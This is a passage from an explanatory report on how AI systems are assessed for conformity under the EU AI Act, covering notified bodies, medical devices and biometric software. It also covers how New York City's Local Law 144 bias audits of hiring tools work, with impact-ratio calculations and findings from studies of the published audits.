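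Systems that keep learning after sale would need constant reassessment if every change required it. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the vendor fixed in advance and described in its technical documentation. The arena's vendor could state, for example, that the software will adjust itself to new photographs every three months, and that an update will take effect only if false matches stay below a set rate. An assessor can judge that plan, but if the vendor writes only that the software will "adapt as needed", an assessor who accepts this approves future versions without knowing how they will change.

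### How medical device rules absorb the AI requirements

Medical device law sorts products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, while higher classes normally need a notified body. Software that helps doctors diagnose cancer is itself a medical device in one of the higher classes. Because it needs outside assessment, the AI Act treats it as high-risk. A class I device that needs no outside assessment doesn't become high-risk under this rule just because it contains AI.

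Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer of a product like the scan software follows the procedure in medical device law. The AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure, so no second one is needed. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adds an assessment of the quality management system under Article 17. It also applies Annex VII's rules on access to data, further tests, access to the model, retraining and periodic surveillance. It does not apply the paragraphs on the Annex VII certificate, so the manufacturer presumably receives the certificate that device law provides. A biometric system that also falls under one of these product laws follows the procedure in that law.

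According to AESIA, notified bodies should fit the AI requirements into the way device law already weighs benefits against risks. Suppose the scan software finds 1,900 of 2,000 known tumours, or 95%. Under device law, an assessor would compare the 100 it missed with the number that doctors miss without it. Under the AI Act's data requirements, the assessor should also ask where the scans came from. If 40 of the tumours were on scans from an older type of machine and the software found 30 of them, its detection rate for that machine is 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. The notified body could then require more tests before hospitals with older machines buy the software.

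The amended article also states that a manufacturer need not choose outside assessment only because its product contains high-risk AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that manufacturers keep any right that product law gives them to rely on harmonised standards instead. This makes little difference to the scan software, which needs a notified body anyway, but it matters more to a toy maker, who can avoid outside assessment by following toy safety standards. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the maker keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until these exist, the maker may have to use a notified body because of the AI, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that AI alone should not make this necessary.

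This arrangement may change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited for those products. The amendments have already removed machinery from Article 43(3), and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. A separate proposal would let the Commission amend the safety requirements for medical devices in a similar way. The German Medical Association (2026) doubts that this would protect patients as well as the AI Act does, and points to the Act's duties for users such as hospitals, including human oversight and control of input data.

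### Who the assessors are

Notified bodies may be public or private. Spain's only notified body for medical devices is its National Centre for the Certification of Medical Devices, while firms such as BSI and DEKRA sell testing and certification internationally.

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the vendor, the vendor's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body may not help design or market high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It must have permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. If it uses outside experts, its own staff must be able to evaluate their work.

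The vendor still usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees, which are lower for small companies. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies hired in this way. A strict assessor could lose customers to a lenient one. Article 45 of the Act makes it harder to shop around by requiring notified bodies to inform one another of certificates they refuse or withdraw. According to AESIA, a vendor can appeal against a refusal but cannot apply again without changing the system or its documentation.

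The Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems itself, including those built into very large online platforms and those whose maker also developed the underlying model. If one of these systems needs outside assessment before sale, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment. In practice, this will mainly concern biometric systems. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body and can end the delegation if the body does the job badly. The vendor still pays the body directly but no longer chooses it, so a body cannot win this work by being lenient.

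A body can assess systems under the Act only after a member state has designated it. Designation is usually based on accreditation. Jacobs and colleagues report that European accreditation bodies prefer the standard for product certifiers to the one for management-system certifiers for the Annex VII procedure, because it includes a review of the technical documentation. A body without accreditation can still apply, but it must submit other documents to prove its competence (Article 29, reproduced in Springlex, 2024).

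Each designation covers particular kinds of AI. Under a new list of codes, a body might qualify to assess medical devices and machine learning that processes images, which would suit the scan software. Expertise in medical devices alone would not qualify a body to assess every kind of AI a device might contain.

The amendments make designation easier for bodies that already assess regulated products. If the product law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. A body that works under several of the listed product laws needs to apply under the AI Act only once.

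Bodies that already assess products may temporarily assess high-risk AI in them if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article sets this date as a deadline for applying, while the preamble limits the temporary power itself to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so a body whose application is still pending in February 2028 might not know whether it can continue. In any case, the temporary period ends before the requirements for AI in products take effect in August 2028.

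The number of bodies designated under the Act so far is uncertain. The European Commission must publish an up-to-date list of them, with each body's identification number and permitted activities (*Article 35*). In March 2026, DEKRA and BSI each announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited them to assess biometric AI. DEKRA called itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act, and BSI (2026) reported that its accreditation was temporary. Neither announcement amounts to designation, so a buyer should check the Commission's list to see whether a firm can issue certificates under the Act.

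There could be a shortage of assessors. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reports that medical notified bodies warned in October 2025 that too few organisations would be able to review AI devices. *Simplification* (BVMed, 2025), a position paper by a German medical technology association, counted 51 notified bodies under the main medical device law that same month, almost all of them authorised to assess medical software. If most of them obtain AI designations, manufacturers will have a reasonable choice of assessor. Biometrics has no comparable group of product assessment bodies.

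### Do product procedures suit AI?

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue that the assessment procedures in product law suit AI poorly. Most of these laws predate the AI Act. Some of the procedures they allow involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system and no later surveillance. An assessor may examine one example of a product and leave the manufacturer to ensure that the rest match it. This works for pressure valves, because valves made the same way should behave alike. But a system that keeps learning can change after the inspection, and a single inspection may not reveal how an opaque model will behave in a new hospital. Feedback from users could also make a system more biased over time. Jacobs and colleagues therefore want assessors to examine both the system and the organisation that maintains it, and to keep checking once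 the system is in use.

The article predates the EU's adoption of the 2026 amendments, and the final text addresses much of this criticism. The original Act guaranteed an examination of an AI product's technical documentation, but not an audit of its maker's quality management system under the AI Act. The Commission's draft amendments added the audit but removed the references to data access and further tests. Under some product procedures, an assessor could then have approved the maker without testing the AI. BSI (2026), which sells such assessments, asked lawmakers to restore the references. The final Article 43(3) restores them, keeps the audit and adds periodic surveillance.

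The amendments did not close a gap in the classification rule. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, including some in its highest risk class. AI in those devices is therefore not classified as high-risk, so it does not have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. A manufacturer could make diagnostic software for one patient, whose life might depend on it, without meeting any of those requirements.

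There is still a good case for using product procedures. A machine learning specialist could confirm that the scan software finds 95% of tumours without noticing that its marks obscure the part of the image a radiologist needs to see. A medical device assessor is more likely to examine how doctors use the whole product. Two separate assessments would also cost more and could produce conflicting demands. This argument is convincing for medical devices, where notified bodies already have experience with software. It is weaker for toys or lifts, because an assessor experienced in testing cables and brakes may not know what to ask about training data.

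### What a certificate supports

A certificate under Annex VII gives the arena more assurance than a hiring vendor's declaration gives an employer, because an independent body with recognised competence has examined the quality management system and technical documentation of the arena's vendor and concluded that an identified system met the Act's requirements. The body can demand further evidence, including the data behind a test result, so a vendor that wanted to hide a bad result would have to deceive it.

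The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the certificate does not show that the software reaches any particular level. It also does not necessarily mean that the notified body tested the software or examined the model's internals. The arena can ask the vendor for the assessment decision to find out which results came from the body's own tests. CE marking does not protect the vendor from product liability, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, so someone harmed by a certified system may still have a claim.

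How many mistakes the software makes also depends on how the arena uses it. Suppose the vendor has shown that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. On a night with 20,000 visitors and 500 people on the list, it makes ten million comparisons, so security staff can expect about ten false alarms. If the arena expands the list to 5,000 people, they can expect about 100 a night from the same certified software.

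If the manufacturer has no test results for the hospital's type of scanner, the hospital can run the software on its own past scans with known diagnoses and count the tumours the software misses.

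## How New York City's bias audit works

New York City's rules for hiring tools are much narrower than the EU's. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor compares how often a tool favours applicants of different sexes and races, and the employer publishes the figures. The law does not require anyone to examine the tool's design, training data or accuracy. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

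### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill that became Local Law 144, defines an automated employment decision tool as software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. To qualify, the software must issue a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, and the employer must use it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The definition normally excludes spreadsheets, databases and junk email filters.

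DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the definition to tools in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. If staff decide that a degree earns five points and a year's experience earns ten, a program that only adds up the points is outside the law, even if it ranks applicants much as a trained model would.

Under the same rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion only if the employer does one of the following:

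- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including people's decisions.

The law applies if the employer in New York gives the CV-ranking tool's score a weight of 40%, a work sample 30% and a phone call 30%. If the employer weights all three equally, it can use the same software without an audit.

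The rule gives no method for measuring how much weight a tool's scores carry when recruiters use their own judgement. If they open only the first 20 of 400 ranked CVs, the ranking alone has eliminated the other 380, so the law probably applies. If they read all 400 and glance at the scores, the employer can argue that it doesn't. One company in New York may therefore need an audit for a tool that another company uses without one. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, whether a hiring tool is high-risk depends largely on the purpose the vendor intends for it.

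The law covers screening at any stage, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). But it protects only employees up for promotion and people who have applied for a specific position. An employer may therefore use an unaudited AI tool to search a CV database and invite the best matches to apply. People the tool passes over at that point never become applicants, so they don't appear in any bias audit.

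The job must also have a link to the city. The law applies if the employee will work in a New York City office at least part of the time, or will work remotely but be attached to one. It also applies to employment agencies located in the city.

### What the employer must do

An employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Before using it, the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, or link to one, along with the date it starts using the tool. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

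The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the jobs page is enough. A New Jersey resident who applies for a job in Manhattan has no right to this notice, even though the employer must still have the tool audited.

The law requires the notice to let applicants request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. Under DCWP's rule, the notice must explain how to make such a request, but the employer does not have to provide an alternative process. An applicant who objects to the software may therefore have no other way to apply, unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles her to an accommodation.

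These duties fall on the employer. The vendor may arrange an audit and share it with its customers, but the employer is liable if the audit is missing or out of date.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional one on the same day. Each later violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so 30 days without an audit could cost an employer up to $44,000. Each failure to notify an applicant is also a separate violation, so a large employer could owe much more. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

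The audit rules do not appear to have changed in 2026. In August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the original law and rule. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes plans to amend the chapter of city rules that contains the hiring provisions, but that chapter covers consumer protection generally. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed proposed rules on junk fees and AI chatbots but none on hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, which could lead to amendments.

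### Who may carry out the audit

DCWP defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. Anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool is ineligible. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the tool's vendor or an employer that uses it, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

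The restrictions on jobs and financial interests apply only during the audit. An auditor could have worked for the vendor the year before, in a department unrelated to the tool, and could take a job there the year after. The rule also allows the vendor to choose and pay the auditor.

Auditors need no licence, accreditation or approval from the city, and DCWP keeps no list of approved firms. The definition of an auditor mentions impartiality but sets no test of technical competence, whereas the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to show that their staff understand the relevant kinds of AI. A public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, made before the rule took effect, argues that the city should regulate auditors too.

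### How the auditor calculates the result

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*:

selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool advances ÷ all applicants in the group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's *scoring rate*:

scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median ÷ all applicants in the group

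The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate

Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The groups come from the form on which US employers report the sex and race of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The auditor compares men with women, then seven racial and ethnic groups, then the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women or Black men. The combinations can show a gap that the broader comparisons miss. If a tool advances 70% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 30% of Black women, the figures for sex alone or race alone will understate how badly Black women do.

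The usual benchmark for these figures is the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from the EEOC's guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.8 just meets that threshold, but it would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced one fewer woman.

Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark, as Filippi, Zannone and colleagues point out in *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper from the audit firm Holistic AI. DCWP states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although employers must still comply with anti-discrimination law. In one of the sample audits in DCWP's rule, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would comply with Local Law 144 once it published the figures and gave the required notices.

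The four-fifths rule may also lose its federal backing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. New York's formulas would still apply because they are in the city's own rules, but employers would lose the benchmark most of them use to interpret the results.

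### Which applicants count

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. DCWP allows two alternatives, each with conditions.

| Data | When an employer may rely on it | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Historical data from the employer's own use of the tool | When there is enough for a "statistically significant" audit | How much is enough, and which period or region to include |
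| Historical data from several employers | When the employer has contributed its own data, or has never used the tool | Whether the employers must be hiring for similar jobs (DCWP says they need not be) |
| Test data | When there is too little historical data | How the auditor creates or obtains the data |

Pooling data from several employers gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at a single employer. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at a hospital, for an impact ratio of 0.5. At the vendor's other customers, it advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. In the pooled data, it advances 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so the ratio is 0.95. The hospital may publish that figure as long as it gave its own records to the auditor.

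A different problem with test data is that they may not reflect how real applicants differ. An auditor could take 500 CVs, make copies with only the names changed, and find almost identical scores for men and women. But the tool might ignore names and still rank real women lower because more women than men have taken career breaks. The published summary has to describe where the test data came from, so an informed reader could spot this weakness.

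Auditors may not guess an applicant's sex or race, for instance from a name. They leave applicants whose sex or race is unknown out of the calculation, and the summary must state how many were left out.

### What happens with small groups

An impact ratio can look precise even when it is based on very few people. Suppose the tool advances 100 of 200 white applicants and 8 of 20 Native American applicants. The rates are 50% and 40%, so the ratio is again 0.8. If the tool had advanced two more Native American applicants, the ratio would have been 1.

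A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. Statisticians usually calculate it from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

√(1/8 − 1/20 + 1/100 − 1/200) = √0.08 ≈ 0.283

The 95% interval runs from 0.8 × e^(−1.96 × 0.283) to 0.8 × e^(1.96 × 0.283), or about 0.46 to 1.39. The tool might therefore advance Native American applicants at less than half the rate of white applicants, or it might favour them. If each group had 200 people and its selection rate were unchanged, the interval would run from 0.64 to just under 1, which would be fairly good evidence of a real gap.

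DCWP does not require auditors to publish a confidence interval and has set no standard for statistical significance. Readers can calculate an interval because the summary must include the number of applicants in each group and the group's selection or scoring rate, but few job applicants will do so.

Dividing every group's rate by the highest rate makes the problem worse, because a small group can have a very high rate by luck. In one of DCWP's sample audits, three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, and their rate of 75% ties with that of Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1 to about 0.75.

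The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. That sample contains 168 people, so the four men make up 2.4% of it and the auditor has to include them. In a data set of 100,000 people, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, even though that is more than enough people for a reliable ratio. A minimum number of people would have been a better threshold than a percentage for excluding groups that are too small.

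Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want to remove the 2% exclusion because it can leave out the groups most at risk of bias. By their figures from the 2020 census, Native Americans who are not Hispanic or Latino make up about 0.2% of New York City's population, and Pacific Islanders about 0.04%. The objection is fair for large data sets, but if applicants matched the city's population, an audit of 10,000 people would include only about four Pacific Islanders, and a ratio calculated from four people would reveal almost nothing. Even when a group is excluded, the summary must give the auditor's reason, along with the group's size and rate, from which anyone can calculate the missing ratio.

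### What the scoring rate misses

The scoring rate depends on who scores above the median, but employers seldom interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. The employer then interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, 18 of whom are men. The interview rate is 18% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.11.

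This can happen when one group's scores vary more than the other's. Filippi and colleagues analyse two groups whose scores both follow a bell curve centred on 50 points. If the standard deviation is 6 points in one group and 14 in the other, half of each group scores above 50, so the scoring rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 64, about 16% of the more varied group qualify and only 1% of the other.

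DCWP's first draft of the rule would have compared the groups' average scores. That method also fails in this example, because both averages are 50. Filippi and colleagues consider the change to the median an improvement, but a measure that uses a single cut-off can still miss bias at all the others.

The researchers also tested the scoring rate on real data covering 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and advanced those who reached 50. For each model, they compared the impact ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's actual cut-off, first by gender and then by ethnicity. In 4 of the 20 comparisons, at least one group's ratio met the four-fifths rule at one threshold but not at the other. In three of those four, a gap at the actual cut-off did not appear at the median. For one model, the ratio for people of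 two or more races was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

The two methods agreed in the other 16 comparisons, so the scoring rate has some use. But this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the researchers expected the results to be similar. The methods would probably disagree more for an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

Filippi and colleagues propose measuring both the average impact ratio across all possible cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. These measures are useful when nobody knows how employers will use the scores. When the employer has a fixed cut-off, they recommend measuring the selection rate at that cut-off, which is simpler and closer to what happens to applicants. The city's formulas are only a minimum, so an auditor can already add this calculation.

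### Is one simple number enough?

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells both software for New York bias audits and its own, more extensive audit. They would gain commercially if the law demanded more, but several of their criticisms are persuasive. They note that the law lets companies use data from any place and period, and that the population figures in some published audits don't resemble New York's. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. This would make the results more current, though a small employer might then have too few applicants for a reliable ratio.

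They also object that auditors depend on data from the audited company. An employer could leave out a department with bad results, and an auditor who received only a spreadsheet might never know. They propose that regulators choose a small share of audited tools at random and run them alongside the developers and auditors to check the data. This would cost far less than checking every tool, and the possibility of a check would discourage dishonest reporting.

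Their broadest criticism is that the impact ratio gives little information about why groups fare differently, or about what happens before and after the tool is used. A model without data on race may still use something related to it, such as the languages a person speaks.

The argument for the impact ratio is that anyone can understand it and check the arithmetic. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino acknowledge that employers can calculate it from ordinary hiring records without deciding who was qualified. More informative measures often require someone to make that decision, and that person may be biased. If every employer publishes the ratio each year, applicants and journalists can look for unusual results, and an employer can ask a vendor why its tool has a lower ratio than a competitor's.

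Publishing the impact ratio is useful, but comparing employers by it requires care because the ratio depends on how many people an employer advances as well as on how it treats each group. If a tool advances 95 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.95, which looks excellent, yet the tool rejects women twice as often as men. A company that interviews almost everyone will tend to have a better ratio than a selective one, even if both use the same software. Ratios can also differ because employers attract different applicants. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but an auditor would need more information than the published summary contains to find the cause.

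### What the ratio cannot show about a tool

An impact ratio does not measure whether a tool predicts job performance. If an employer replaced the CV-ranking software with a lottery, every group's ratio would be close to 1, given enough applicants. To find out whether high scorers make better employees, someone would have to compare applicants' scores with their later performance, which Local Law 144 does not require.

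The ratio does not determine whether the tool is lawful either. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer may be liable for a tool with a discriminatory impact unless it can show that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. Suppose a delivery company's tool has a ratio of 0.7 for women because it screens for experience lifting heavy loads. That may be lawful if the work requires it and no fairer test would do, but the same ratio would be much harder to defend for an office job.

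A good ratio does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim. Local Law 144 preserves applicants' right to sue, and DCWP refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A company could have a ratio of 1.0 for women overall and still have rejected a woman because she was pregnant.

The required calculations also leave out age, disability, religion and every other trait except sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that ranks people lower if they graduated before 1995 will mostly harm older applicants, but if it harms older men and women of every race equally, all the published ratios could be 1.0. A tool that marks down employment gaps may reject people who took time off for cancer treatment. An auditor is free to test for these effects, but would first need to know the applicants' ages and which of them have a disability.

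## What New York's published bias audits show

Two research teams have examined the bias audits that employers published under Local Law 144. They found few audits, and most of the impact ratios in them were favourable. But many of the audits left out large numbers of applicants or used data that revealed little about the employer's own hiring.

### How many employers published an audit

In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and applicant notices on the websites of 391 employers, as if they were applying for jobs there. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and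 emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with a bias audit and 13 with a notice, including 11 with both.

That is a rate of about 5% for audits, but it is a poor estimate for the whole city. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. It could also include employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot study, which would raise the rate. But the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and they missed two audits that the emails turned up.

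A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. It may also have chosen not to publish an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the violations, because they don't know which employers use a covered tool.

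Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. All of them may be right, since coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool's output, but nobody outside the company can check that.

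Wright and colleagues would make coverage depend on the tool's purpose instead. Any software that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data would need an audit, however the employer claimed to use it. This would cover some employers that barely look at the scores, but it would let the city treat a missing audit as a violation once it knew an employer had the software.

### How researchers collected 116 audits

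*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits. The team found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, containing 116 audits, each of one tool used for one type of job. Two of the six authors work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has filed complaints about hiring software, so the team did not start out neutral. But it has published its data and code, so other researchers can check its figures.

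Finding the reports took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. The researchers searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and one audit often led them to others by the same firm. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began archiving copies. One report disappeared before they could verify their data, so they had to leave it out. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public repository and keep earlier ones available.

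Three firms produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use application-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. However, not all of these companies hire in New York, and the law does not cover all tracking software.

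Many reports also lacked basic information. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they could not tell which job the tool was for. In some tables, a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections printed beside it.

Audits are required every year, but the researchers found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and audits from late 2023 were still valid when the search ended. A few of the follow-up reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so they added little. Few reports gave the tool's version number, so it was hard to tell whether a changed ratio reflected a change in the software.

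### What the impact ratios show

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found a much lower rate, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8 in 13 different reports, partly because they counted ratios rather than audits. A full audit has up to 23 ratios, and a single low one puts it among the 53%. If an audit has 20 ratios and each independently has a 3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

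Some of the low ratios are therefore probably due to chance, especially in small groups. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. Gerchick and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the rest.

Other errors make the results look better than they should. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the city's formula requires. DCI did most of these audits, and its way of combining data sometimes led it to divide by the rate of a group other than the highest. Another auditor apparently divided by the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data. Leaving out tiny groups is statistically sensible, but changing the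 comparison group can change the ratio a great deal. If three groups advance at rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, the third group's ratio is 0.67 under the city's formula but 0.8 when compared with the second group.

The published audits may also show better results than the unpublished ones. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people in the auditing industry for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion to the Cornell study. Wright and colleagues report that interviewees said many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These are recollections, not measurements, and auditors benefit if people think more tools need auditing. But their account is consistent with one documented case, in which an employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic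 areas and did not respond when the researchers asked about it.

An employer may have a financial reason to keep a poor result private. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for breaking the law at $547,500 a year. A federal or private discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 might become evidence in one. They suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio. That would give the audit a consequence but also give employers with poor results another reason to hide them, so it would work only if the city knew which employers were using the tools.

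### Where the data came from

About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which the other 9% used.

Some of the test data could not have revealed bias in the tools being audited. For example, a 2024 audit of a tool from the company Landed used a random number function to generate scores for fake applicants. When a computer draws every score at random from the same range, about half of each group will score above the median, and with enough applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1. The result would be the same even if the real tool rejected every woman, because the scores did not come from the tool.

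In another audit, by BABL AI, HackerRank's image analysis system had the same selection rate for every group in the test data. That might mean the system treats everyone alike, or that the test cases were too easy to reveal a difference.

Audits that use records of real applicants can pool data from several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

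The researchers also found identical results under different employers' names, which they call "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of hiring assessments from the vendor HireVue, and these audits probably included some results from the same analyses. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI, and pooling may explain them. But an applicant who compares Pfizer's audit with Burlington's may be reading some of the same figures twice, and a researcher who counts each audit as separate evidence will overestimate how much is known about these tools.

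Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues described serious difficulty getting data they felt they needed, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Wright and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that most employers lease their tools, so usually neither the employer nor the auditor it hires has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the software. Some auditors also worried that the law leaves so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose the data that make it look best. For example, Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process around it, or only part of that process.

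### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked race or sex data for some of the applicants the tool assessed. In several, these applicants far outnumbered those with known data. The city's formulas exclude these applicants, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change the results.

For each group, they asked what would happen if every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to it. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of these people and highest if it selected them all:

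selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

Here "selected" and "known" count only applicants known to belong to the group. Dividing each limit by the highest group's rate gives lower and upper bounds for the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants, a rate of 0.5, and no group had a higher rate. The group's reported impact ratio is 1.0. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If they all belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate would be 50/150, or 0.33, and its ratio to the original highest rate of 0.5 would be 0.67. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 100/150, or 0.67, and the same ratio would be 1.33.

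If this group's rate were at the upper bound of 0.67, it would be the highest, and the ratio for a group with a rate of 0.5 would fall to 0.75. Either group could therefore be at a disadvantage even when the reported ratio is 1.0.

Small groups have the widest bounds. If the tool selected two of the four applicants known to be Pacific Islanders, and the race of 20 other applicants is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 92%.

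Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The actual share of ratios that low is probably smaller, because the bounds assume that all the missing applicants belong to a single group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely and call the bounds "demonstrative". When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%. In the example above, if the group makes up a tenth of the known applicants, this second assumption would give it only five of the 50 missing ones, and its ratio would be between 0.95 and 1.05.

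The 28% is the more informative figure, but the assumption behind it may be too generous. If applicants who fear discrimination are more likely to leave the form blank, the unknown applicants will include a larger share of people from the groups the audit is meant to protect. Based on earlier work, the researchers also thought the known and unknown applicants were unlikely to have the same demographic mix.

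Auditors could narrow the bounds without guessing anyone's race. The employer usually knows the tool's result for each applicant, including those who left the form blank. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example, the ratio is lowest when only the 25 it rejected belonged to the group. The group's selection rate is then 50/125, and the ratio is 0.8. The ratio is highest, at 1.2, when only the 25 it selected belonged to the group. The possible range shrinks from 0.67–1.33 to 0.8–1.2. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex, which New York does not require.

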